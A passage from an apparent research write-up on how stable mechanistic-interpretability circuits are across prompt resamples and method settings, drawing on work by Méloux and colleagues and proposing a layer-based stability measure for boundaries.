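Redrawn prompts changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is surprising because both should introduce similar sampling error if the datasets are the same size. The bootstrap may therefore exaggerate how much a circuit would change in a real repeat. The last row is also not directly comparable with the others, because Méloux and colleagues did not reword the prompts for one of their three tasks.

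Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. Seven versions of the method were compared on each task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. When the task was to compare years, two versions produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges, with only 3 edges in common. When the task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence, one circuit of 9 edges shared only one edge with the most typical circuit, which had 6.

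Some of the variation arises before anyone selects a circuit. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With a common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Edges are then kept or dropped by applying a cut-off to the averaged scores, so a small difference in an edge's score can determine whether it appears in the circuit.

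They recommend reporting how much a circuit varies over at least 100 resamples of the prompts, and tentatively suggest calling it stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. None of the three averages in the table meets that standard. They also recommend reporting how the circuit changes with the settings and the strength of the intervention.

These numbers describe circuits, so they don't indicate how unstable boundaries are. Finding a circuit takes many separate decisions about edges, any of which can go wrong, whereas a boundary rule picks one position on a curve. Layers also have an order, so two boundaries can differ and still be close. In the bootstrap of the invented accuracy curve with 200 prompts, two resamples would select the same layer only about 47% of the time, but they would be within one layer of each other about 96% of the time. The Jaccard index doesn't account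 for near misses, so the stability of a boundary should be measured in layers, for example by the share of resamples within one layer of the reported position. That measure would still cover only variation between prompts. Méloux and colleagues resampled data and varied settings in three models with fixed weights, and did not test whether a retrained model would have the same circuit.
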